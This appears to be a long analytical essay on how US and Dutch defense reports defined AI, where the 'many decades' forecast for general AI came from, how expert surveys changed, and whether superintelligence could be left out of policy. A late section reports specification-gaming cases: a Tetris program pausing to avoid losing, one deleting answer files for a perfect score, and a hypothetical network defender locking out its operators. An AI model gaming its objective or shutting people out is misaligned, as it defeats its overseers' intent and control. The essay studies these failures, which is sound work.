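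As Allen pointed out, the definition includes decades-old aircraft autopilots and missile guidance systems. It also includes tax preparation software, which companies successfully marketed as AI in the 1980s. People later stopped calling it AI, another case of the AI effect. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had an equally broad definition. Kroenig and Kazteridis (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, described AI as computer automation that enables machines to do "complex thinking".

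Either definition would cover a superintelligence, but the subject was not discussed. Allen came closest when he remarked in passing that someone who claims a system "uses AI" most likely means machine learning, which is "a far cry" from an autonomous intelligence that equals or exceeds people in every category. He promised to cover "everything that the vast majority of DoD leaders need to know", which evidently did not include general AI. That is an understandable choice for a short introduction, and he did tell managers about more immediate dangers. For example, a program trained to spot vehicles in satellite pictures of deserts will probably do worse in grassland or tundra. But the Congressional Research Service had at least given a forecast that readers could dispute, while Allen left out general AI without giving a reason, which is harder for readers to notice.

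Congress wrote a more elaborate definition into Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The Congressional Research Service reproduced its five parts, which in shortened form are:

1. a system that works in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that gets better at a task by learning from data;
2. a system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning, communication or physical action;
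3. a system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human, for example a neural network;
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a robot or software agent that perceives, plans, learns and makes decisions in order to achieve goals.

Congress's 2018 definition of AI covers a program that tells apples from tomatoes, and it would also cover HAL. In 2016, the Pentagon's research office had told JASON that coping with unpredictable conditions would take general machine intelligence, yet Congress listed a very similar ability first in its definition of AI as a whole.

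Section 238 also required the secretary of defense to produce a definition of AI by August 13, 2019. In November 2020, the Congressional Research Service reported that the government still had no official definition.

The same section called for a study of the Pentagon's readiness for AI. The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the military, for an independent assessment along these lines. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) drew on 102 interviews with officials, companies and academics, including the National Security Commission on AI, another advisory body. The interviewees did not agree on what AI was, or on whether the Pentagon would benefit from a single definition.

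Tarraf and colleagues decided not to define AI. They wrote that a definition based on tasks that "normally require human intelligence" is simple but has no practical use, because it doesn't help the Pentagon work out what it is spending on AI or what talent it needs, and that it also feeds the hype. Definitions based on techniques go out of date, and those based on specific capabilities depend on predicting what machines will be able to do, which is difficult. The following year, the center's own guide, by Allen, kept the definition they had criticized.

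Instead, Tarraf and colleagues sorted AI by how the Pentagon would use it. "Enterprise AI" does office work, such as managing personnel records. "Operational AI" works in combat, for example in the Patriot missile defense system. "Mission-support AI" falls between the two and includes Project Maven, which helps analysts in the United States go through drone video. An application's place on this spectrum depends on how much control people have over its surroundings, how much data and computing power it has, how fast it must work, and how bad a failure would be.

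For planning, this has an advantage over sorting systems by breadth. Recognizing cats in web pictures and recognizing missile launchers on a battlefield are both narrow tasks, and they may look much the same to a user. Tarraf and colleagues considered the first already feasible and were unsure about the second. They expected enterprise AI to be widely used within about five years of investment, but most operational AI to take more than ten.

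Their scheme works best if each system has one use. If a single system could manage personnel records, search drone video and help direct a battle, it would belong in all three categories, and planners would have to decide separately how far to trust it in each.

### The Dutch exception

De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, with financial support from the Dutch Ministry of Defense. They distinguished narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, much as the American writers did. But they suggested that the three could be seen as "consecutive generations" of AI, whereas the White House had seen a chasm.

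De Spiegeleire and colleagues reported in 2017 that most experts expected AGI by the middle of the century and superintelligence relatively soon afterwards. The middle of the century was then about 33 years away, which fits "decades" and arguably even the Congressional Research Service's "many decades". But they added that this was "within the time horizon of current long-term defense planning", whereas Horowitz had looked ahead two decades. Much of the difference in scope therefore came from how far ahead the writers wanted to plan, which does not follow from the definitions of "narrow" and "general".

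Money was another reason to look beyond narrow AI. De Spiegeleire and colleagues made a table of the three types of AI against four layers of defense, which widen from the armed forces to include the defense ministry, the rest of the government, and the companies and citizens who can contribute to security. Most military work on AI was in one corner of the table, narrow AI for the armed forces. The United States and China would spend heavily there, and a small country could not compete. The report therefore advised small countries to watch the leaders, buy from them when it made sense, and put more effort into the rest of the table.

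De Spiegeleire and colleagues based their argument about superintelligence on prehistory. They wrote that humans are slow and weak compared with many animals and have no claws or venom, but came to dominate the planet because of their intelligence and their ability to cooperate with strangers. They concluded that the arrival of something more intelligent than humans would require "extraordinarily careful human consideration". *AGI Safety Literature Review* makes a similar argument about agents with conflicting goals. The history of other species suggests what might be at stake in such a conflict, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with people's.

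De Spiegeleire and colleagues asked whether governments could work together on "the AI control issue" while building up their own AI, and suggested that small and medium-sized powers might be well placed to take the initiative. The last of their seven recommendations was to "start thinking about artificial superintelligence" and to contact the researchers who already were. This was vaguer than their advice on narrow AI, which included making a prioritized list of applications that the armed forces could introduce quickly. The superintelligence recommendation would also have cost little to follow, and they thought it might open up new ways to engage with China and Russia.

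## Where did the claim that general AI was decades away come from?

The Congressional Research Service based its statement that experts "generally agree" general AI is "many decades" away on the 2016 White House report, whose wording was more cautious. A later edit broke the reference. Surveys of AI researchers available by 2018 supported a middle estimate of several decades, but they also showed that researchers saw a real chance of general AI coming much sooner.

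### Following the footnotes

The Congressional Research Service published the first version of its report on April 26, 2018. Its sentence about general AI ends with footnote 5, "Ibid., pp. 7-9," which refers to the White House report cited in footnote 4.

On page 7 of that report, the National Science and Technology Council predicted that general AI was "at least decades" away, a view it attributed to "the private-sector expert community". The Congressional Research Service changed the private-sector experts to experts in general, and "at least decades" to "many decades". The council's phrase sets a minimum that two or three decades would satisfy, whereas "many decades" is an estimate of a longer period.

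The council did not name the experts or cite a survey showing that they agreed. In footnote 14, it instead reported that expert opinion on the arrival of AGI "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now". In 2016, 2030 was 14 years away, so at least some experts did not share the consensus. The Congressional Research Service did not pass this range on to Congress.

The rest of footnote 14 is about past mistakes. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't establish a minimum wait for general AI, because experts had also underestimated progress. One page earlier, the council wrote that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had "surprised AI experts". On one image recognition test, the best system's error rate had fallen from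 26% to 3.5% in four years.

The council was more definite in its cover letter than later in the report. In the letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. On page 23, the council cited a survey in which half of the respondents thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. In a footnote on the same page, it warned that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips", according to one large review. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. The council therefore recommended that the government watch for milestones and revise its list of them as expert opinion changed. A member of Congress who read only pages 7 to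 9 would not have seen any of this.

From 2020, such a reader would not even have found the forecast. The reference broke in these steps:

1. In April 2018, footnote 4 cited the White House report, and footnote 5, on general AI, referred back to it.
2. By January 2019, new notes earlier in the text had turned these into footnotes 8 and 9. They were still next to each other, as they were in November 2019.
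3. By November 10, 2020, the Congressional Research Service had inserted a note about machine learning between them. It cites Greg Allen's guide for Pentagon managers and took the number 9. The note on general AI became footnote 10 but still reads "Ibid., pp. 7-9", so it now refers to Allen's guide.

On those pages, Allen explains how machine learning differs from rules that people write, and why it had recently become so useful. His reasons include larger datasets, more computing power and better algorithms. He makes no forecast about general AI anywhere in the guide. If anything, those pages help explain why AI was improving quickly.

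This clerical slip doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it does suggest that nobody checked the sentence against its source while updating the text around it. Between the first two versions, "self-driving vehicles" became "navigation" in the list of things narrow AI could do. Later versions changed the date given for the start of AI research from 1956 to the 1940s and added new spending figures. The estimate of "many decades" stayed the same for two and a half years.

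### What researchers had actually told surveys

Two Oxford philosophers, Müller and Bostrom, conducted the survey on page 23 of the White House report and described it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies. The people they contacted had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or two conferences on AGI, belonged to the Greek AI association, or were among the 100 most-cited authors in the field. To avoid terms associated with a particular camp, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

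Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts. Many of the others had attended the AGI conferences and were presumably more optimistic about building AGI. The objection is fair, but counting only the leading experts changes the result less than one might expect. The 29 highly cited authors gave medians of 2024, 2050 and 2070.

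Neither set of answers fits the White House's cover letter, which called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. A straight line between the median years given for a 10% and a 50% chance puts the chance by 2036 at about 41% for all respondents and about 28% for the highly cited authors.

Müller and Bostrom also asked what would follow high-level machine intelligence if it were achieved. The median respondent saw a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of its arrival. On average, respondents put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 18%, and the highly cited authors put it at 8%. In its summary of the survey, the council mentioned that most respondents expected AI to surpass people eventually but left out their estimates of the danger.

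A larger survey was available by the time the Congressional Research Service wrote its report. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The team compared the respondents with a random sample of those who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations and country of origin.

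Grace and colleagues set a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom, requiring unaided machines to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061.

"Many decades" is a fair description of 45 years, and this survey would have been a better source for the Congressional Research Service's sentence than the one it used. But the same forecast included a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025, which was seven years away when Congress received the report in 2018.

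### How a distant median can hide an early chance

Both figures come from one curve. Each person gave three pairs of numbers, such as a 10% chance in 15 years, 50% in 40 and 90% in 100. The researchers fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% after nine years and 50% after 45.

The surveyed researchers' combined probability of general AI grew by roughly one percentage point a year from the start. The median of 45 years doesn't show this, because it marks only when the probability reaches 50%. Someone who was certain that general AI would arrive in 40 to 50 years could have the same median, and could safely ignore it for decades.

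This matters to defense planners because weapons last a long time. Suppose a weapons program began in 2018 and was due to run until 2048. A planner who had heard only that general AI was 45 years away would assume the weapon would be retired first. But a straight line between the survey's two points gives about a 36% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2048, and about a 24% chance by 2038, the end of the two decades that Michael Horowitz chose to consider.

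The 10% and the 45 years come from the same people and the same curve, so anyone who dismisses the 10% because people are bad at estimating small probabilities has little reason to trust the 45 years. The 10% is also an average. It might mean that every researcher thought there was a 10% chance, or that a tenth of them were sure and the rest thought it impossible. If the second is closer to the truth, then experts did not "generally agree".

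By the end of the nine years, in 2025, machines did not do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast gave this result a 90% chance, so the result isn't evidence against it.

### How the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. This group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years, compared with 45 years for tasks, and a 10% chance within 20 years, compared with nine for tasks.

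This is odd, because if a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The gap appeared again when the team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) could not explain it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but they suggested some possible reasons. Respondents may have thought about when employers would actually replace their staff, although the question told them not to. The question about occupations also came after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real examples may have made people more cautious.

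A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. The researchers asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of such machines would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the machines would be by then. Both methods measure how the same probability rises over time, so the results should match. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the team averaged them.

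Answers also depended on where respondents had been undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave 74 years. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a person's answer. American officials who consulted researchers educated in the United States would therefore have heard unusually long forecasts, and "many decades" may have been an accurate report of what they heard.

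These effects are as large as the differences that policymakers cared about. A writer in 2018 could have cited the same survey for a date in the 2060s or one well into the 22nd century, depending on which question they chose. The surveys are still useful because repeating the same question shows whether the answers change.

### What has happened to the forecasts since

Survey answers hardly changed for several years. The table shows the years by which researchers in the main surveys thought general AI had a given chance of arriving. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), one of these surveys, which Horowitz co-wrote, reports answers from late 2019.

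| Survey and year of the answers | What machines must be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Every or almost every task people can do | – | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2029 | 2060 |
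| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 |

So the median forecast was still about 40 years away when the Congressional Research Service updated its report in November 2020. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The 2023 survey was also much bigger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that the wider sample had much effect. The forecast for occupations also moved, from 2164 to 2116.

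Other forecasters changed their minds even more. On Metaculus, a website where people predict events and build up a track record, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 by June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report largely drafted by language models, found in early 2026 that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

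Some forecasters still expect AGI to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article about whether anyone will be able to grade such forecasts. That definition sets a much higher standard than the White House's, which required only that a machine seem as intelligent as a person, so the same panel would presumably expect the White House's version earlier.

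The panel expected faster progress in software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028.

Figures from this panel have also changed meaning when people repeated them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid-progress scenario for 2030. The institute had asked the experts to guess what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best, not how likely it was. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording in its own report after critics complained.

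Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared recent forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that he had underestimated progress too, even though he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

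The forecasting record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. The forecasters were largely junior AI professionals who already expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Predicting a year of test scores correctly doesn't prove them right about 2040, but it is some evidence in their favor that they did well while more cautious groups fell behind.

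Defense readers now see very different forecasts from the one Congress received. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), in the trade publication Defense One, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Experts still disagree by decades, as they did in 2016 according to the White House's footnote 14. But the earliest date in that footnote was 14 years away, and some experts now think superintelligent AI could be about one year away.

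## Did it follow that superintelligence could be left out of policy?

A forecast of several decades does not by itself settle what a government should do. A writer who wants to get from "general AI is far off" to a policy that leaves out superintelligence needs several more claims, and most of the defense reports left some of them unstated. Pieced together from those reports and the White House's, the argument runs roughly like this:

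1. Today's AI systems are narrow.
2. General AI will not come from extending narrow systems.
3. General AI is therefore decades away.
4. Extreme harm from AI, such as a permanent loss of control, requires general AI.
5. Policy can therefore leave extreme harm aside for now.

### Testing the steps

The claim that AI systems were narrow was empirical, and it was true in 2016. But it described the systems of that year, so someone has to check it again as new ones appear.

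The claim that general AI will not come from extending narrow systems is also empirical, but it is harder to check because it is a prediction about research. The National Science and Technology Council based it on decades of failed attempts. Seventeen pages later, the council reported that some researchers expected general AI to come from "gradually broadening the capabilities of Narrow AI systems" until a single system could handle a wide range of tasks. The council did not mention that this view conflicts with its description of a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI.

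Even if that route fails, another might be shorter. Survey respondents at the time also gave general AI a real chance of arriving well before the median forecast date.

How much a late warning would matter depends on what happens after general AI arrives. The council described the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines are far ahead of people. In a footnote, it said that such explosive growth was far from certain, and that machine intelligence might plausibly keep improving gradually even after passing the human level. The council did not have to decide which was right, but waiting is much safer if improvement is gradual, because governments will then have time to respond once general AI exists. If it is explosive, they need to have prepared beforehand.

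Whether extreme harm requires general AI depends on the harm. A superintelligence is general by definition, but people could in principle lose control of a system that does only a few things. This step in the argument therefore has to rest on evidence about how narrow systems behave rather than on definitions.

The final step is partly a value judgment. Suppose an official accepts that there is a 10% chance of general AI within ten years. Whether the government should prepare depends on how bad the result could be, how much early work would help, and what else the money could buy. Governments prepare for many events they consider unlikely, including nuclear war.

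*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) gives an example of how easily people confuse the forecast with the value judgment. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and that it was therefore no threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance. Most of the defense reports likewise gave a date and did not discuss whether preparing early would be worthwhile.

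### The case for leaving it out

A defense analyst in 2018 was advising people who had to buy equipment, write rules for using it and train crews. They could test an image classifier before putting it on a drone, but they couldn't test a superintelligence because nobody had built one or knew how it would work. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which he said nobody could do "productively" before anyone had set foot there. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that this is mainly a doubt about whether early work can achieve anything, and that a person could share it while believing the danger is real.

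Narrow systems were also dangerous enough to occupy analysts, because they were brittle and militaries were in a hurry to use them. Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising." He thought the real danger was that countries would believe they were in an arms race and rush to deploy unsafe AI. On this view, officials who spent time on superintelligence would have less time for a problem that could cause a war within a few years.

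Analysts who raised superintelligence also risked their credibility. Six days before the White House report came out, Baum (2016) wrote that many people in AI had received the recent focus on superintelligence poorly, considering it irrelevant at best and a distraction from existing problems at worst. The public comments that the White House had collected show the same impatience. In one of them, included in MIRI's selection *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs", not in serious policy discussions.

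Sven Koenig, writing for the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, had a more substantial reason. People who overestimate AI may use it carelessly where it doesn't work, and their disappointment can lead to a backlash against the whole field. Ilachinski's generals, who heard that they could easily adapt a poker program to military operations, illustrate the first problem.

Some of this impatience was directed at a view that people who worried about superintelligence did not hold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI told the White House that the concern had little to do with Hollywood's "emergent consciousness". He worried that AI systems "may pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals are not quite what people intended.

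These are good reasons for a report on military procurement to cover only narrow AI and leave the distant and uncertain risks for someone else to study. But if every analyst who advises a government makes the same reasonable choice, nobody studies those risks. The White House could not assume that another office would do so, because its report was meant to cover the whole federal government.

### "Almost exactly the same policies"

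The council made a different kind of argument, which would make most of the weak steps unnecessary. It wrote that the federal government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears of superintelligence were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the milder security, privacy and safety risks of existing AI, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If this is right, officials don't need to know when general AI will arrive.

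For research, the claim holds up well. Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, suggested four topics to the White House that he considered "shovel ready":

- **Scalable oversight:** making a system behave as intended even when people can check only a little of what it does.
- **Interruptibility:** making sure that a system has no incentive to resist when people interfere with it.
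- **Reward hacking:** stopping a system from taking its objective so literally that it finds a destructive shortcut.
- **Value learning:** working out what users want without asking them directly, even though people are not perfectly rational.

Bostrom proposed these topics because of long-term concerns, but someone who thought superintelligence was impossible would still want all four problems solved in a household robot. The council's report quotes a similar list from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that uses a cleaning robot as its example. If engineers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, told the White House that these were the right problems to keep in mind for making "better and safer real-world products".

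It is less clear that the same safety methods would work in both cases. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told a White House workshop that extensive testing was the most effective way to avoid unintended outcomes. He said developers should make a long list of the bad things that could happen and create tests to rule them out. This is sensible for a program that labels photographs, because its developers can fix whatever they missed. Andrew Critch of MIRI agreed that trying things and seeing what happens was useful at present, but he did not want anyone to build superintelligent machines that way. He recommended starting work on a theory that could predict how such a machine would behave before anyone ran it, even in a test.

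The claim fails for policies that concern models themselves instead of their uses. The council discussed regulating AI by product, mainly self-driving cars and drones, and recommended starting from the rules that already covered the risk. If all AI is narrow, this approach makes sense. An image classifier becomes dangerous when someone puts it in a car or a weapon, so the government has little reason to ask how much computing power went into training it. But a sufficiently capable general system might be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. A government that took this possibility seriously would want to know about the largest training runs while they were happening.

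Protecting a model's weights is a more mixed case. The weights are the learned values in a neural network, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A military would guard the weights of a narrow targeting system too, so the fears affect how much protection is justified, not whether to protect weights at all. Someone who steals a program for telling apples from tomatoes can use it only for that, but someone who steals a general system can use it for almost anything. That could justify defending a private company against foreign intelligence services, which would be absurd if the company only had a program for sorting fruit.

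In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go much further. They argue that countries can deter each other from destabilizing AI projects because such projects are easy to sabotage, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters. They combine deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and strengthening a country's own economy and military. Governments already did the last of these for narrow AI, but it is hard to imagine a country threatening to strike datacenters over advances in a narrow capability such as image recognition.

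In other cases, people with different fears made similar recommendations. Soares asked policymakers to encourage AI designers to cooperate, so that they would not race to build advanced systems. Scharre also worried about races, but for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

The council limited its claim to the "near-to-medium term", and the claim depends on that limit. In 2016 tracking large training runs would have turned up little to worry about. Even MIRI recommended against "broad regulatory interventions", partly because experts were so uncertain about AI's future. The two sets of policies were similar because general AI seemed distant. If it might arrive within a few years, officials have to decide how to handle training runs and model weights, and their decisions will depend on whether the fears are justified. The argument therefore relies on a forecast that general AI is distant,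 although it appeared not to need one.

### Three readers of the White House report

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved of the council's conclusion. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), he wrote that the report "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", by which he meant machines exceeding human intelligence and replacing people as the dominant species. He called narrow systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that disappointing progress in AGI would improve in the foreseeable future.

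MIRI, which exists because of concerns about superintelligence, also liked the same passages, calling the report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI "reasonable". It was pleased that the report acknowledged superintelligence and recommended research, whereas Bundy liked the report for setting the subject aside. Both could agree with the report because of its phrase about the "same policies". MIRI's reading is closer to the text, since the council wrote that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, although it didn't want the issue to be the main driver of policy.

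Bundy did object to how the report handled narrow and general AI. Like Grosz and Stone, he thought people wrongly expect a machine that excels at one task to cope with others. He put this down to experience, since until recently every intelligent thing people had met was an animal with some degree of general intelligence. Bundy thought the public could not sensibly debate the Singularity without understanding this mistake, and that the report had "nothing to say" about it. That is slightly unfair, because the council warns against this inference in its fourteenth footnote, though a footnote is a poor place to educate the public.

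Bill Hibbard, who wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, was the least satisfied of the three. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, began with a quiz asking whether AI's promise was comparable to the hookah, mobile computing, or the first appearance of life on Earth together with the evolution of the human brain. The council had mentioned that many people compared it to mobile computing. Hibbard chose life and the brain, and he suspected that the officials knew better but did not want to alarm anyone.

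His reason was that minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. This supports the possibility of general AI but gives no date, so it doesn't refute the council's forecast. The council had recommended transparency for state and local AI systems that receive federal money. Hibbard's more useful point was that the public should have a right to know the purpose and workings of "all advanced AI systems", including private ones.

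Hibbard recognized that publishing how AI works could help people build dangerous systems, so he proposed a government effort to "detect and analyze all powerful AI systems", similar to existing efforts for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Nobody would set up such a program for self-driving cars and translation software. His proposal was therefore a policy that depends on whether the fears about superintelligence are justified, and he made it six weeks after the council wrote that there were hardly any such policies.

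### Harm without general AI

The council and the defense reports could still have been right to set superintelligence aside if narrow systems stayed under control. The evidence on whether they did was already mixed. CNAS's own primer describes a series of programs that gamed their objectives.

A Tetris program avoided defeat by pausing the game just before the final brick landed. In a boat race, another program scored more by circling through targets that kept reappearing than it could have by finishing the course. A system that developed new tactical rules for a naval strategy game gave its top score to a rule that had learned to take credit for other rules. Researchers evaluated another program against files that contained the correct answers, and it received a perfect score by deleting the files.

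These programs were all narrow and had no intent to deceive. Their designers had chosen a score to stand in for what they wanted, and the programs raised it in ways the designers had not anticipated. A loophole is often easier to find than a real solution. This is the failure Soares was worried about, on a very small scale.

CNAS saw that it could also happen in defense. Suppose a military trains a system to keep malware off its networks. The system could learn that people are a major source of malware and lock them out, or it could take a computer offline so that nothing could infect it. Either action would satisfy the objective but could be disastrous in the middle of a battle.

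CNAS's usual remedy for brittleness was a person who could step in when a system started to fail. This works only if the person can act quickly enough. In 2012, the trading algorithms of the financial firm Knight Capital made 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes and lost $460 million, which wiped out the company. The algorithms were simple by 2018 standards. Stock exchanges now have automatic circuit breakers that suspend trading when a price moves too fast, and on one day in 2015 they tripped more than 1,200 times. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out that battlefields have no such circuit breakers, so automated weapons that react to each other could start a "flash war".

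Some security writing did address loss of control. Three weeks before its primer, CNAS published *Technology Roulette* (2018), in which Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, predicted that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions, through accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions. He thought that keeping people "in the loop" had little and declining benefit, and that deterrence would not help because it discourages attacks, not accidents. To address these risks, which do not depend on general AI, he recommended designing systems so that people can recover from failures, and working with opponents on shared controls and ways to report accidents.

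But Danzig expected mishaps that a country could survive and plan for. The same is true of CNAS's examples. Someone could always restart the Tetris game, and the owners of a network that locks them out can cut its power. So these cases are good evidence that narrow AI can cause severe harm and temporary losses of control. They are weaker evidence about permanent loss of control, because it still seems plausible that a system would need broad abilities to keep people from stopping it.

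Drexler (2019) raised a different problem in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that broad abilities don't have to belong to a single system. He observed that engineers build systems with many abilities by combining parts that each do one thing. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, has separate components for vision, planning and speech. He expected this to continue until AI services covered practically every task, and called the result "comprehensive AI services".

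The most important of these services would develop new services. AI research consists of tasks that engineers can automate one by one. As they do, research speeds up, which makes it easier to automate the rest. No individual system has to rewrite itself or understand the whole process. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can. Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" in his model means effectively the same as "general" in AGI.

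This is a problem for the argument that begins with narrow systems, because the observation that "all current AI systems" are narrow could be true without being reassuring. An official could inspect every component, correctly classify each as narrow, and conclude that general AI was still far away, even though the components together could do whatever a general AI could.

Drexler thought that current technology posed no catastrophic risks and that a world of AI services would be safer than one with a single superintelligent agent, since services can have limited goals and check each other's work. He also expected leaders to have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because speed matters less in those decisions and people can evaluate a machine's advice. But he accepted that the advantage of faster reactions could push armies to give AI control over tactics. He also recognized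 that malicious people could use the services, and that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. He thought conventional AI risks would probably arrive sooner than people expected, and that extreme ones, though easier to avoid, might too.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a January 2019 response by someone who had discussed Drexler's model with him several times, called the ideas important but expressed skepticism about many of the conclusions. However, the case against excluding superintelligence from policy needs only the modest claim in his model that many narrow systems can add up to something broad. It doesn't depend on whether people will prefer services to agents.

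### Near-term and long-term

Academics who studied AI's effects on society had a similar dispute, with "near-term" and "long-term" in place of "narrow" and "general". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they make peace based on their shared interest in AI.

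Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They argued that people who care about the distant future should pay attention to current policy, because research directions and collaborations that begin now could significantly affect what happens later, and that people who care about current problems could use long-term work on forecasting and contingencies. Their first point resembles the council's view that dealing with today's risks is good preparation for later ones. But the council concluded that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy, while Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh saw the connection as a reason to take both seriously.

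Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused trouble because they mix up four separate matters of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. As an example, they cited the White House report, which treats "long-term" concerns and concerns about AGI as the same thing.

The defense reports left out more than their focus on existing capabilities required. That focus was reasonable, but it didn't limit them to mild, immediate or well-understood effects. A flash war would involve existing kinds of AI and could be as extreme as any war. A narrow AI system that changes how rivals view nuclear deterrence might have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that choosing between two clusters leads people to neglect such combinations, along with systems more advanced than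 today's but well short of AGI.

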